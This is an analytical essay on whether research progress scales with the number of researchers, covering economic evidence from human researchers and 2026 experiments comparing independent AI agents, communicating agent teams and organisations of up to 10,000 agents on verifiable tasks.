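How far progress per unit of research effort has fallen depends on what counts as effort. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate that it fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which companies they include and how much of each company's research they count. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. If cancer research is measured by papers instead of clinical trials, effort rose only 3.5-fold and progress per unit of effort hardly fell. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then began to decline.

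The company figures are the least reliable, because sales depend on much besides new ideas and young companies usually grow faster than old ones. The chip figures answer the objection that total research effort could grow while effort per product stays the same, as in the rival models where a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. Transistor density is a single, well-defined goal, and the effort devoted to it rose 18-fold.

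Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that a popular explanation for slow productivity growth, that good ideas are running out, may be wrong. Companies have to adopt an idea before it raises national productivity, so growth could slow even if researchers found ideas as easily as ever. This is a serious objection to the figures for the whole economy, but a much weaker one to the chip figures, which measure progress by the density of transistors on a chip.

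### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

These records seem to contain what a forecaster needs, since the number of researchers rose enormously and the rate of progress is known. But as long as growth is steady, they cannot show how much progress would speed up if the number of researchers suddenly jumped. Taking logarithms of the economists' formula shows why:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln c + λ ln R − β ln A

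If growth is steady, the left side is constant, so λ ln R and β ln A must rise at the same rate. The record therefore shows only the ratio of A's growth rate to R's, which equals the returns parameter, r = λ/β.

For Moore's law, transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 6.8 per cent, so r is about 5. This record is consistent with both λ = 1 and β = 0.19, and λ = 0.5 and β = 0.10. If λ is 1, the 18-fold increase in effort would have made progress 18 times as fast had chips not become harder to improve. If λ is 0.5, it would have made progress only 4.2 times as fast. In either case, the added difficulty cancelled the whole speed-up. Further steady growth would not distinguish the two cases, however long it lasted.

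The same ambiguity affects the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Progress in chips per unit of effort fell 18-fold. If λ is 0.5, duplication and other effects of crowding account for a factor of 4.2, and harder problems account for another factor of 4.2. The whole fall comes from harder problems only if λ is 1.

Estimating λ separately from β requires a period when effort departed from its trend. After a sudden increase in effort, progress speeds up by an amount that depends on λ, then slows again as the extra discoveries make further ones harder. With the growth rates for chips, half of a small speed-up would fade in about 10 years if λ is 1 and in about 20 years if λ is 0.5. A long and precise record could in principle show which value is right, but effort tends to grow smoothly and progress is hard to measure year by year, which helps explain why Erdil and colleagues often could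 not distinguish λ from zero. Companies also hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so faster progress after a burst of hiring may have little to do with the extra staff.

### Attempts to estimate λ separately

Kremer got separate values for λ and β by combining an equation for ancient growth with one for modern growth. In the general version of the model, population grows at a rate proportional to population raised to the power λ − sβ, where s is the share of income that goes to landowners. His estimates of that power range from 0.91 to 1.43, so he took it to be 1. With a land share of one third, this gives λ = 1 + β/3. For the modern period, he assumed that technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, so λ = 2β. Together, the two equations give λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

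At λ = 1.2, twice as many people make progress 2.3 times as fast. That is possible if people in larger populations exchange more ideas and specialise more. But the calculation treats everyone as a researcher in both periods, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Research effort in the United States has grown by about 4 per cent a year since the 1930s. Replacing 1 per cent with 4 per cent in the modern equation gives λ = 3 and β = 6, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress eight times as fast, which is hard to believe.

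Kremer's λ also includes the benefits of very slow changes, such as the cities, writing and universities that a growing population can create over thousands of years. It therefore does not predict the effect of doubling a research staff next year.

Bloom and colleagues similarly expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more when research effort doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually, so λ could be lower in the short run than in the long run. They report no consensus on its value, use λ = 1 for their main results and check them with λ = 0.75. Their choice is reasonable for their purpose, since progress per researcher falls with either value. In a forecast for a thousandfold increase in researchers, however, research would become 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75 and 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1.

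λ may not be the same for all research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled when the US Air Force should pay several teams to attempt the same thing. Parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. If each of ten independent approaches has a 5 per cent chance of working, trying all ten gives a 40 per cent chance that at least one works. This is eight times the chance from trying one, as if λ were 0.9. If each approach has a 50 per cent chance, trying ten only doubles the chance of success, as if λ were 0.3. Extra researchers are therefore most useful on problems that any one of them would probably fail to solve.

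### Less able researchers

Progress per researcher may also have fallen because the average researcher became less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able candidates tend to become researchers anyway, a larger profession has to recruit less able ones.

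Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. People who moved from research to other graduate jobs earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers also became more unequal as the profession grew, as one would expect if the newcomers' abilities varied more. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from this evidence that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to university.

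Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for talent by measuring research effort through spending, since a less able researcher is paid less and so counts as less effort. But they divided that spending by the average graduate's pay. As they acknowledge, if the average graduate has also become less able, that pay has risen more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. Their method would then exaggerate the growth of research effort.

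The estimate of 49 per cent depends heavily on the link between pay and ability. Pay can become more unequal for many reasons, and some excellent researchers leave for reasons other than money. Ekerdt and Wu provide some independent support in a 2026 appendix. Scientists and engineers from a younger generation scored lower on an aptitude test than those from an older one, while other workers' scores showed no such decline. In comparisons of patents from the same year, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the newer inventors also had less experience and may have had to learn more before they could contribute anything new.

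If the estimate is right, research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and each unit of effort achieved more than earlier studies implied. In a revised summary, Ekerdt and Wu say this halves the fall in research productivity. In the 2024 version, the estimate makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, equivalent to multiplying r by 1.85. The estimate does not give a separate value for λ. When the 2026 appendix adds λ to the model, technology again grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the labour force.

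A shortage of talent can look like a low λ. If the share of workers in research triples while their average ability falls by 49 per cent, the total ability devoted to research, relative to the labour force, rises by a factor of only about 1.5. Someone who counted researchers without adjusting for ability would infer a λ of 0.4 even if no two researchers duplicated each other's work. An estimate of λ from human researchers may therefore combine the effects of duplicated work and falling average ability.

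### Émigré chemists and mathematicians

Sudden migrations are useful evidence because they change the number of researchers in a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects. After 1933, many Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany and Austria for the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American inventors' patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. It remained higher into the 1950s, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

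The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which later American prospects could not have influenced. They still found a substantial increase.

The gain came mainly from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, rather than from higher output by the Americans already working there. The 31 per cent increase therefore reflects both the émigrés' ideas and a larger number of researchers. If the number of inventors also rose by 31 per cent, the result would be consistent with λ = 1, but if it doubled, λ would be about 0.4. Some of the newcomers may also have left other fields, in which case American invention as a whole rose by less than the comparison suggests.

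The collapse of the Soviet Union had a very different effect on American mathematics. Soviet authorities had opened letters from abroad and required special permission to publish abroad, so mathematicians in the two countries rarely worked together and had come to specialise in different subjects. From 1984 to 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's summary of the research (2012). American mathematicians in subjects where the Soviets were strong suddenly had many more new colleagues and competitors than those in other subjects.

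Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published less after Soviet émigrés arrived. They became less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' own students did better than other students at the same institutions, but students of Americans in the overlapping subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

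The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the papers that Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics grew much. Measured by published papers, λ would be close to zero.

### Limited jobs, limited pages and limited ideas

The number of papers may have stayed the same because journal space and university posts were limited, even though a λ near zero would normally suggest that the extra mathematicians mostly duplicated other people's work. Suppose the journals in a subject have room for 1,000 papers a year and universities have a fixed number of posts. If 100 more mathematicians arrive, the journals will still print 1,000 papers, however many new theorems the newcomers prove. Some existing mathematicians will lose their posts and give up research, so the number of active researchers will rise by less than 100. More posts and pages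 would raise output, because the theorems those mathematicians would have proved are still there to be found.

If mathematics has run short of theorems that current methods can prove, more academic posts and journal pages will not help. The extra mathematicians will duplicate others' proofs or reach the same theorems slightly sooner. Economists set λ below 1 to account for this kind of duplication.

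Comparing countries helps to separate these explanations. Once a theorem is proved, it is no longer an open problem in any country, so if a shortage of theorems to prove had caused the losses, mathematicians in the same subject should have suffered about equally everywhere. Borjas and Doran found large differences between countries, which they could explain by how many émigrés each country received and how closely its mathematicians were tied to the international market for papers. This is good evidence that competition for jobs and journal space mattered. A shortage of theorems may also have contributed, since a loss that was the same in every country would not appear in this comparison.

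Patents have no equivalent limit. A patent office can grant a patent for every invention that meets its standards, and a chemical company can hire another inventor if it expects the inventions to be profitable. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two migrations, although American chemists may also have had more to learn from the Germans than American mathematicians had from the Soviets.

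The studies agree that the people already in a field did not become more productive when talented newcomers arrived. Other research that Borjas and Doran cite suggests that the benefits of a talented colleague depend on working closely together. Fabian Waldinger found that doctoral students in Germany suffered when the Nazis drove out their supervisors, but that the supervisors' remaining colleagues did not become less productive. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found that when a star scientist died, the star's co-authors became much less productive.

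### Leading papers in large fields

Readers' attention is limited too. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. When a subject published more papers in a year, already-famous papers received a larger share of citations, and the list of its most-cited papers changed more slowly. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received about 9 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited or to displace the work they built on.

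Chu and Evans suggest that when too many papers appear at once, researchers cannot read them all carefully, so they rely on well-known work. This makes it harder for a new idea to get enough readers to be compared with established ones. If this is right, a large field could contain many good ideas that its researchers never use, and adding researchers could make the problem worse.

But citations measure attention, and a field can progress while its most famous papers stay the same. Engineers may go on citing the paper that introduced a standard method long after others have improved it. Large fields also tend to be older, so their researchers may have already made the most important discoveries. The pattern could also be partly statistical. When papers receive few citations, their ranking changes by chance every year, but when the leading papers receive thousands, their order is bound to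 be more stable. The study is therefore better evidence that large fields concentrate attention on a few papers than that they produce fewer discoveries.

### Patents in cities

Cities provide the main evidence for a λ above 1. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that the number of new patents in American metropolitan areas rises as population to the power 1.27. A city with twice as many people has 2.4 times as many patents, or about 20 per cent more per resident. But the number of inventors rises almost as steeply, as population to the power 1.25, so the larger city has only about 1.4 per cent more patents per inventor.

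The powers also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. A narrow boundary may leave out suburbs where companies have their laboratories, while a wide one includes farmland and small towns. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most of the quantities they examined rose roughly in proportion to population. For those that didn't, the power changed considerably with the boundaries.

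Inventive people also choose where to live. If the best engineers move to San Francisco, inventors there will be more productive than average even if they learn nothing from one another. Enrico Moretti tried to avoid this problem in his 2021 study *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* by following the same inventors as the number of other inventors nearby changed. His estimate implies that an inventor in a cluster ten times as large would produce about 17 per cent more patents. In July 2026 the American Economic Review published a comment by Michael Wiebe on the study, so the estimate is best treated as contested.

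Even a perfect comparison of cities would not reveal λ for a whole country. Suppose that current technology allows exactly 1,000 patentable inventions a year, and that every inventor in the country is equally likely to reach each one first. A city with twice as many inventors would get twice as many patents, so patents would seem to rise in direct proportion to research effort. But doubling the number of inventors everywhere would produce no extra inventions. Comparisons between cities miss the effect of duplicated work, which λ is supposed to measure, because when one city's inventors reach an idea first, the loss falls on another city.

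## Teams of AI agents measured at different sizes

Researchers who can pay for the computers can give the same problem to one AI agent, then to ten, then to a hundred, and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with human mathematicians. An agent is a language model that can run programs, edit files and work on a task for hours without supervision, and a company can start any number of identical ones from the same point. In 2026, several research groups compared teams of different sizes, of up to 100 agents, and AI companies reported single projects that used 1,000 or 10,000.

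Nearly all the controlled experiments use tasks with a verifier, a test that reliably scores any solution, such as a proof checker or a timed benchmark. The simplest way to use more agents on such a task is to run N of them independently and keep the highest-scoring result, a method called best-of-N. The alternative is an agent team, in which several agents work on one task and can see or message one another.

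### Independent agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison. It covers 12 tasks, including writing fast programs for graphics chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on the browser task) in its own copy of the working environment. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. On each task, about 100 agents worked alone and another 100 or so worked in teams of ten. Teammates could post and read notes on a shared forum, but they had no manager or assigned roles.

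The table gives average results for single agents and single teams on six of the tasks, and the best results from larger numbers of agents or teams. Higher scores are better, but the units differ from task to task.

| Task | One agent | Best of 10 agents | Best of 100 agents | One team of ten | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem formalisation | 3.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
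| Graph classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Attention program for a graphics chip | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 109.0 |
| Advertisement placement | 62.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Text-generation program for a graphics chip | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

Adding more independent agents soon brought little further improvement. Across the 12 tasks, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement over a single agent that about 100 achieved, and 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent. When the same number of agents worked in teams of ten, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and the average margin across all 12 was 27 per cent. However, Wang and colleagues had only about 100 single-agent runs and ten or eleven team runs per task. Each result for 100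 agents therefore depends on a single highest score, and another hundred agents might have done noticeably better or worse.

### Why the best of many attempts rises slowly

Suppose that agents' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N scores will usually be close to the level that only one agent in N exceeds. If that level is u standard deviations above the mean, and u is large, the share of agents above it is about

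e^(−u²/2) / (u√(2π))

Setting this share equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

u²/2 + ln u + ½ ln(2π) = ln N

When N is very large, the first term on the left is much bigger than the other two, so u is roughly √(2 ln N). Therefore:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

This calculation is like the one for the best net-maker's lead in Henrich's model, but it uses a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution.

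The approximation overestimates the best agent's lead at realistic team sizes because it drops the two smaller terms. It puts the best of 100 agents 3.03 standard deviations above the mean, but the exact lead is 2.51. The exact lead is 1.54 for ten agents, 1.87 for 20, 3.24 for a thousand and about 4.9 for a million. So 20 agents should get 74 per cent of the gain from 100, well within the range that Wang and colleagues measured. Going from 100 agents to a million would not quite double the gain.

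The results for graph classification, in which agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, fit the formula well. Single agents' scores had a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7. The best agent actually scored 81.5. For teams of ten, the standard deviation was 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92.1. The best team actually scored 95.1.

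The formula also shows how much teamwork must raise the average score for teams to beat separate agents. Putting 100 agents into teams of ten leaves ten results to choose from instead of 100. If the teams' scores vary as much as single agents' scores, the expected best falls from 2.51 to 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so teamwork has to raise the average by more than 0.97 standard deviations. In graph classification the teams' scores varied less, so the average had to rise by more than 1.4 of the single agents' standard deviations. It rose by 2.3, well above the required gain.

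In theorem formalisation, agents fill gaps in a computer-checkable proof of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The score is the percentage of gaps they fill. The formula predicts 14.8% for the best of 100 agents and 47.4% for the best of ten teams. The actual scores were higher, at 19.0% and 54.8%, because a few runs did far better than a bell curve would predict.

The formula was too optimistic on most of the other tasks. In nine of the 12, it predicted that the best of 100 agents would score higher than any agent actually did. Scores on the attention program clustered just below a ceiling of about 12, and in advertisement placement a few failed runs inflated σ without making excellent runs any more likely. On three tasks, the formula also wrongly predicted whether teams would beat independent agents. So even though √(2 ln N) grows very slowly, the formula would overestimate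 the value of a million independent agents on most of these tasks. It could underestimate that value on theorem formalisation.

σ measures how much copies of one model differ from run to run, so a strong but consistent model gains little from repetition. Wang and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger and more expensive model whose scores varied little. On theorem formalisation, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of ten small agents. But eight small teams scored 52.0, while five GPT-5.6-sol agents, at the same total cost, scored 47.9. At equal cost, the small teams won on four of the eight tasks with enough data. More agents can therefore sometimes make up for lower ability, at least when a verifier can find the best result among many poor ones.

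### One large team or several small ones

Wang and colleagues also tested single teams of 16 to 100 agents on four of the tasks. Scores at first rose unevenly with team size, but teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On two tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

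Part of this disadvantage arises because one large team produces only one result, so nobody can pick the best of several. In graph classification, small teams averaged 79.0, and a team of 100 would have to average 95.1 to match the best of ten small teams. But that does not explain why scores fell as teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. The likely reason is that agents copied each other too much, as people did in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups. In one run with a smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In their posts, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

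But the evidence for the fall is weak. Wang and colleagues ran only two teams of 64 and two of 100 on each task, except for the attention program, where they ran a single team of 100. If the two sizes were equally good, all four scores would still fall by chance about one time in 16. The forum may also have been poorly suited to large teams, which wrote thousands of posts. Its index showed them only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while small teams saw the whole list. A better way of finding old results might allow a larger team to keep improving.

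Ten teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, graph classification, two teams of 50 each scored 100, the maximum, so either team alone beat ten teams of ten with half as many agents. Twenty teams of five scored 77.6 on that task, below the score of 100 independent agents. The best team size evidently depends on the task, and a few runs are not enough to locate it precisely.

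A team's organisation mattered as well as its size. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work and received all the reports, teams did worse than independent agents on all three reported tasks. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average for teams with a forum. The workers spent time waiting for the manager and never heard from one another.

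A leader can still be useful in a different arrangement. In *AReaL-RSI*, the teams that beat independent agents had a leader that gave advice and chose which findings to pass on, while four agents each worked on the whole task. The teams' specialised roles seem to have mattered too, because agents that only shared findings produced slower chip programs than independent agents in two of the seven comparisons, once by 31 per cent. Each comparison used one run per arrangement, so chance could account for some of the differences.

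Teams also helped less when the model was better. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teams still won clearly on the pollution task and the attention program, but three tasks were ties, and on another chip program their lead shrank from 11 per cent with ten agents to 2 per cent with 100. Theorem formalisation had shown the study's largest benefit from teamwork, with teams of Qwen agents nearly tripling the score, but independent DeepSeek agents led DeepSeek teams by about one point whatever the number of agents. Harder tasks might restore the advantage of teams for strong models.

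Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, also found an intermediate optimum, but they measured the use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, instead of quality. They had between one and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising with team size, and an agent may use few tokens because it has little to do. The result is a warning about how many tokens coordination can use, but it does not show that eight agents build the best software.

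### When communication helps

Five agents that communicate can do as well as many more working independently on a suitable task. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that solves fewer than 1 per cent of the games alone, because the games are too easy for newer models to show a difference. The agents recorded findings and scores in shared files. The researchers instructed them to start with different approaches, to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better, and to vary it when they did.

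Across 25 games, teams of five agents solved 8.0 per cent, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2 per cent. It took 33 independent agents to match a team of five and 13 to match a team of three, so the advantage grew with team size. However, teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. Independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens to match a team of five, compared with 6.6 times as many agents.

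The figure of 33 depends heavily on a few trials, because all the successes by teams of five came in four games. Lone agents had solved one of these games in six of 64 trials, two others in one trial each, and the fourth in none. The figure would have fallen to 21 if lone agents had succeeded one more time in each of the two games they had solved once, and risen to 64 if they had succeeded one fewer time in either.

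The game that no lone agent solved is stronger evidence. Teams of five solved it in 65 per cent of their 20 trials. Lone agents failed in all 64 of theirs, so a lone agent's true chance of solving it is probably below about 5 per cent. At that rate, five agents working independently would have at most about a 21 per cent chance that any of them solved it, so communication clearly helped beyond the extra attempts that come with more agents. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves also failed, so the team's advantage was not simply a longer search.

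Park and colleagues traced how such gains arise in another task, packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and found a way to try every rotation within the time limit. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. Their program filled 94.5 per cent of the area on average, against 88.3 per cent for the best single agent and a previous record of 89.4. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents, so both methods used the same number of agents.

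Four agents also worked as a team to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. After 96 hours the team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human program and 3,160 for the best from four agents working independently. At one point an agent's version had fallen slightly behind the team's best. Best-of-N would have discarded it, but the agent combined it with another agent's design and set a new record.

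Communication did more harm than good when agents had little time to work, because each agent needs enough time to find something worth sharing. On the puzzle games, independent agents outperformed communicating ones until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual number of moves among five, the team did worse than the single agent.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical computer tasks in which an agent often can't tell whether one partial solution is better than another, two communicating agents also did no better than two independent ones, though they beat a single agent. Park and colleagues suggest that without reliable feedback, agents may abandon a good solution for another agent's worse one. This is plausible, but a pair may also be too small to benefit, whatever the quality of the feedback. In Wang and colleagues' graph classification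 task, where feedback was reliable, pairs that communicated for six hours averaged 57.4, almost the same as the 57.6 for the better of two independent agents.

### Plateaus and fresh starts

Agents can also stop improving because of what they remember. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four independent agents and a communicating team of four on two programming puzzles, a chip simulation and the training of a small language model. Each arrangement had the same total budget. Four independent agents beat one on three of the four tasks, but their progress usually slowed. On one puzzle, their best score rose only 1.2 per cent over the second half of the budget.

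Tan and colleagues found that agents made smaller changes as their record of past attempts grew. On this puzzle, a typical edit by a team member shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the reasoning behind it from 28,000 tokens to 7,000. The researchers therefore interrupted the team three times, each time deleting everything except the best program so far and restarting all four agents from it. In 32 of 36 restarts, the agents found a better program before the next interruption. On average, the restarted teams finished 10 per cent ahead of independent agents and 22 per cent ahead of a single agent.

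That comparison combines the effects of communication and forgetting. To separate them, Tan and colleagues took groups that had stopped improving on the puzzle and gave each agent 30 more attempts, with or without its memory. Teams that kept their memories improved by 1.4 per cent, while teams that lost them improved by 9.2 per cent at less than two thirds of the cost. Single agents that lost their memories improved by 4.5 per cent, and independent groups by 7.0 per cent. The order of the three gains after forgetting is uncertain, because there were only three runs of each kind and the results varied widely, but in all three arrangements agents improved more without their memories than with them.

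This result makes every plateau in the size comparisons harder to interpret. A group that stops improving may have run out of good ideas or may only be stuck, and more agents with the same habits would add little in either case. But restarts also gave smaller gains each time. On the puzzle, the best score rose by 11.2 per cent after the first restart, 4.8 per cent after the second and 1.7 per cent after the third. Part of the slowdown came from the task becoming harder, or from the score approaching its limit.

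### Agents trained to work together

Most of these experiments tested models on kinds of teamwork they had not been trained for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle as long-term colleagues without a clear hierarchy. If so, the measured returns to team size partly reflect the agents' poor social skills, which training could improve.

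Zarov and colleagues trained the model Avalon-M1-Mini to work in an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Training rewards the agents for their joint result. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, hiring specialists raised the score from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent. Two other models without this training each did worse in the same organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

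Much of this gain comes from doing more computation. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's improvement. Making eight independent attempts and choosing among them also produced similar scores. The organisation's main advantage was speed, as it needed about a third of the single agent's estimated running time. If all nine agents took part, a threefold speed-up corresponds to λ = 0.5. This is one of the few results here that translate directly into the parallel exponent, because it compares the time needed to reach the same score. It covers at most nine agents, and the times are calculated rather than measured.

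Zarov and colleagues also found that the lines of code the organisations wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, which allow many different strategies, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. This difference makes sense because a fixed specification limits how much code a program needs.

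They warn that these powers are only descriptive. N leaves out the chief executive, who also writes code, so even output exactly proportional to the total number of agents would give a power of about 0.73. Counting every agent raises the powers to roughly 0.57 overall, 0.91 for open-ended tasks and 0.43 for the others, as estimated from the smallest and largest teams. Output on open-ended tasks may therefore have been nearly proportional to the number of agents, but a range of one to eight specialists is too narrow to support predictions about thousands.

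Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. On EdgeBench, a collection of research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, a lone agent from the same project scored 0.185. Organisations with up to two, four and eight specialists scored 0.192, 0.198 and 0.181. The largest organisation did no better than one agent, although larger organisations had written much more code in training. In the long training tasks, coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight, which still left the largest organisation far more time for other work than a single agent has. More of its work must have been duplicated or added little to the final score.

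### Teams of a hundred to ten thousand

Anthropic has tested larger teams of a stronger model. According to Zarov and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, compares teams of one to 100 agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. Scores keep rising up to 100 agents, with diminishing returns. In one test, agents had to formalise mathematics with only a way to send messages. A team of 100 organised itself into two levels, with about a dozen agents directing the others on behalf of a leader. On a task about a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

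These results make it unlikely that the fall between 64 and 100 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment reflects a general limit. Anthropic's Claude teams had a better model, twice as much time and different tools, any of which could have raised the best team size. Since these teams stopped at 100 agents, the results don't show whether scores would continue to rise at 1,000.

Anthropic has also run a project of that size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database. In September, dozens of agents had produced the first complete version in 11 days. The 1,000 agents finished in 30 hours, about nine times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

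If "dozens" means 50, a ninefold speed-up from 20 times as many agents would suggest a λ of about 0.7. But the later agents ran on a newer model and used different tools, and Anthropic already knew that the job was possible and how one group of agents had done it. If the better model and tools account for a threefold speed-up, λ falls to 0.4. The comparison shows that a team of 1,000 can finish a very large proof quickly, but it does not isolate the effect of team size.

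The largest known run produced a new result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a computer-checkable version, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all 10,000 worked throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Wang and colleagues' entire study used about 95,000 agent-hours.

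An organisation of this size solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but how much its size contributed is unknown, because OpenAI did not repeat the attempt with fewer agents. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried even a single-agent run. A thousand agents might never have found the proof. If they had, λ over this range would be 0 if they took the same 88 hours, 0.5 if they took 280 hours, and 1 if they took 880 hours.

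OpenAI's researchers also helped direct the work by deciding which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems and passing insights between groups. This provided some of the separation and selective contact that helps smaller teams, so the result does not show what 10,000 agents would do without human direction and with only a message board. Companies are also more likely to announce a success than a large run that found nothing, so announced successes cannot show how often such runs succeed.

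### What scores on fixed tasks leave out

The parallel exponent depends on how much sooner a larger group reaches the same point, which few of these studies measured. It can't be worked out from scores alone, since a rise in the best graph classification score from 81.5 to 95.1 could mean that research is going 1.2 times or ten times as fast. Many tasks also have a maximum score or an optimal solution. Larger groups reach this limit first, so extra agents look less useful than they would on a problem with more room for improvement.

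Best-of-N scoring also leaves out most of the work. In theorem formalisation, independent agents may have filled different gaps in the proof, but the comparison counts only the gaps filled by the best agent. Merging all their correct proofs could have produced a higher score without any communication between the agents. In open-ended research, different results can all be valuable, and 100 agents can work on 100 separate questions. As long as there are enough good questions, total progress could be nearly proportional to the number of agents, even if adding a second agent to each question would help little.

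Research, however, often lacks a reliable verifier. If a reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the results, the top-scoring result would be only half as far above average as with a perfect verifier, or 1.25σ instead of 2.51σ for 100 agents. Six agents with a perfect verifier would do as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best team without a verifier would be a problem of its own. Checking also takes more work as the number of results grows, whereas in most of these experiments it was automatic.

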